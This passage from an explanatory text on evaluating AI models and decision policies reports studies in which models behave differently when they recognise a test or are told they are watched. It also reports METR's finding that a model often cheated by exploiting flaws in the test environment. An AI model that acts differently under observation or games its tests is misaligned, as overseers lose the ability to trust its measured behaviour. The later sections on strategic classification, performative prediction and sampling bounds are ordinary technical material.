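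Direct comparisons of behaviour in tests and real use give mixed results. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of how well six OpenAI models respect warnings. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of similar cases from real use. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models that correctly guessed the test's purpose succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, while those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded in 22.8%. A test can therefore underestimate real performance as well as overestimate it. However, the researchers matched the test and real cases only approximately.

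In other experiments, researchers tell the model about the test or the monitoring. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes a study of ten models that had to follow rules at odds with values such as sympathy. Depending on the model, they followed the rules about 5 to 50 percentage points more often when told that someone might monitor their answers than when told that nobody would. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results in which a single line announcing a benchmark reduced the rate at which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being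 tested have little effect on what they do.

Test scores also depend on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out, and the result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

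| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | over 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Repeating the tasks would narrow the intervals, but it wouldn't show which row matches the model's ability on real work, which may not have the same flaws.

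One remedy is to let the system work as usual in the real world, then grade a random sample of the finished episodes. The policy can't treat the graded episodes differently, because they are chosen only after it has acted. If the policy is frozen and conditions don't change, 740 independent episodes again give an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability. The drawback is that any failures found this way have already happened in the real world.

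### When the environment responds to the policy

The guarantees can carry over to an environment that reacts to an agent's actions, provided the simulator includes those reactions. In the pricing example, the simulator includes a competitor who sees the owner's price before deciding on a promotion. The competitor could also learn from the owner's behaviour during an episode, since his memory is part of the hidden state. The guarantees do not carry over when people respond in ways the simulator leaves out, or when they respond to the policy itself, for example because its owner has published it.

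Strategic classification is a one-step case of an environment that reacts to the policy. Suppose credit scores run from 0 to 1, a bank lends to everyone who scores at least 0.6, and past data show that exactly these people repay. Once applicants know the rule, each can raise their score by up to 0.2 through cosmetic changes that don't affect whether they repay. Everyone who started at 0.4 or above now gets a loan. If the original scores are spread evenly, a third of the borrowers default, although the rule made no errors on the old data. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 restores the original set of borrowers, but people who started between 0.6 and 0.8 now have to make cosmetic changes to get a loan they would have repaid anyway. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters analysed such problems in *Strategic Classification* (2016) as a game in which the decision-maker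 announces a rule and each person then responds in their own best interest.

To evaluate a rule correctly, one has to apply it to the scores people will have after responding to it. The complexity that matters is then that of the rule and the response combined. In the bank example, the response only shifts each cut-off by 0.2, so the combined class still has VC dimension 1. In general, the combined class can be more complex than the rules alone. Ravi Sundaram, Anil Vullikanti, Haifeng Xu and Fan Yao introduced a "strategic VC dimension" to measure the combined complexity in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2021).

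Performative prediction covers more gradual reactions, in which the distribution of the data depends on the rule in use. Suppose the shop sells bread that goes stale overnight, at a price of 1 and a cost of 0.4 per unit. Fuller shelves attract more customers, and once people are used to a stock level S, daily demand is 0.3 + 0.5·S. The owner counts everyone who asks for bread, including those she turns away, and sets the next stock level equal to current demand. If she starts at 0.2, she moves to 0.4, 0.5, 0.55 and so on towards 0.6.

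When she stocks 0.6, demand is also 0.6, and her records give her no reason to change. A replay of recorded demand predicts that a stock of 1 would earn only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 a day, compared with 0.36 now. But a stock of 1 would raise demand to 0.8 and earn 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.40. *Performative Prediction* (Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt, 2020) distinguishes a stable rule, like the stock of 0.6, which is best for the data it produces, from an optimal rule, like the stock of 1, which is best once its effect on the data is included. The paper shows that repeated retraining leads to a stable rule if, roughly speaking, the data change little enough when the rule changes.

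A limit on how strongly the environment reacts also bounds the error of a replay. In the bread example, demand moves by at most half the change in stock, and each unit of demand is worth at most 1. If the owner replays data collected at a stock of 0.6 to evaluate another level S, her estimate is therefore off by at most 0.5·|S − 0.6|. At S = 1 this bound is 0.20, which equals the error above. She can rely on her records to evaluate small changes in stock, but needs new data for large ones.

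### Evaluating pairs of policy and response

If the evaluator can simulate the possible responses but doesn't know which will occur, she can ask for accurate estimates of V(π, ρ) for every policy π and every response ρ. With n policies and k responses, the finite-class bound becomes

m ≥ ln(2nk/δ)/(2ε²).

For 1,000 policies, 1,000 responses and ε = δ = 0.05, about 3,500 scenarios are enough to bring each policy's lowest estimate over the responses within 0.05 of its worst-case value. The policy with the highest such estimate then has a worst-case value within 0.10 of the best available. But simulating all one million policy-response pairs separately takes 3.5 billion episodes, and the guarantee covers only the listed responses.

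The proof for trees can fail for infinite policy classes when the response depends on the policy itself. The proof treats two policies as the same if they take the same actions at every node of the sampled trees. But a competitor who has read both policies can respond to differences in what they would do outside those trees. If he can respond to each policy arbitrarily, he has the same effect as the simulator in the coin-toss problem, where each action had its own set of unlucky random numbers. The class of returns can then be too complex for uniform convergence even if the policies are simple.

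*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) uses uniform convergence over combinations of strategies, one for each player. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If all estimated payoffs are within ε of their true values, then in an equilibrium of the estimated game, no player can gain more than 2ε in the true game by switching, for the same reason as in policy selection. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) extends this approach to other properties of games. It treats all of a game's randomness as a single random condition, much like a scenario.

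Many evaluations use only one simulated opponent with fixed behaviour. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win count 1 and a tie 1/2, and suppose the simulated opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each:

| Policy | Value against the fixed opponent | Value once a real opponent has adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.500 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.625 | 0 |
| Always scissors | 0.375 | 0 |
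| Random move | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With enough episodes, the estimates in the middle column are accurate for all four policies, and the evaluator selects paper. A real opponent who notices this will switch to scissors and win every time.

Testing against a fixed opponent thus gives misleading scores when the real opponent can learn about the policy and has a better reply than the simulated one, especially if the policy was optimised against that simulated opponent. A fixed opponent is adequate when the other side doesn't react, as with the weather, or when the evaluator only wants to know how the policy will do before anyone has adapted. To check for hidden weaknesses, the evaluator can train a new opponent against each finalist. Apart from sampling error, the finalist's score against this opponent is an upper limit on its worst-case value, because a stronger opponent might lower the score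 further.
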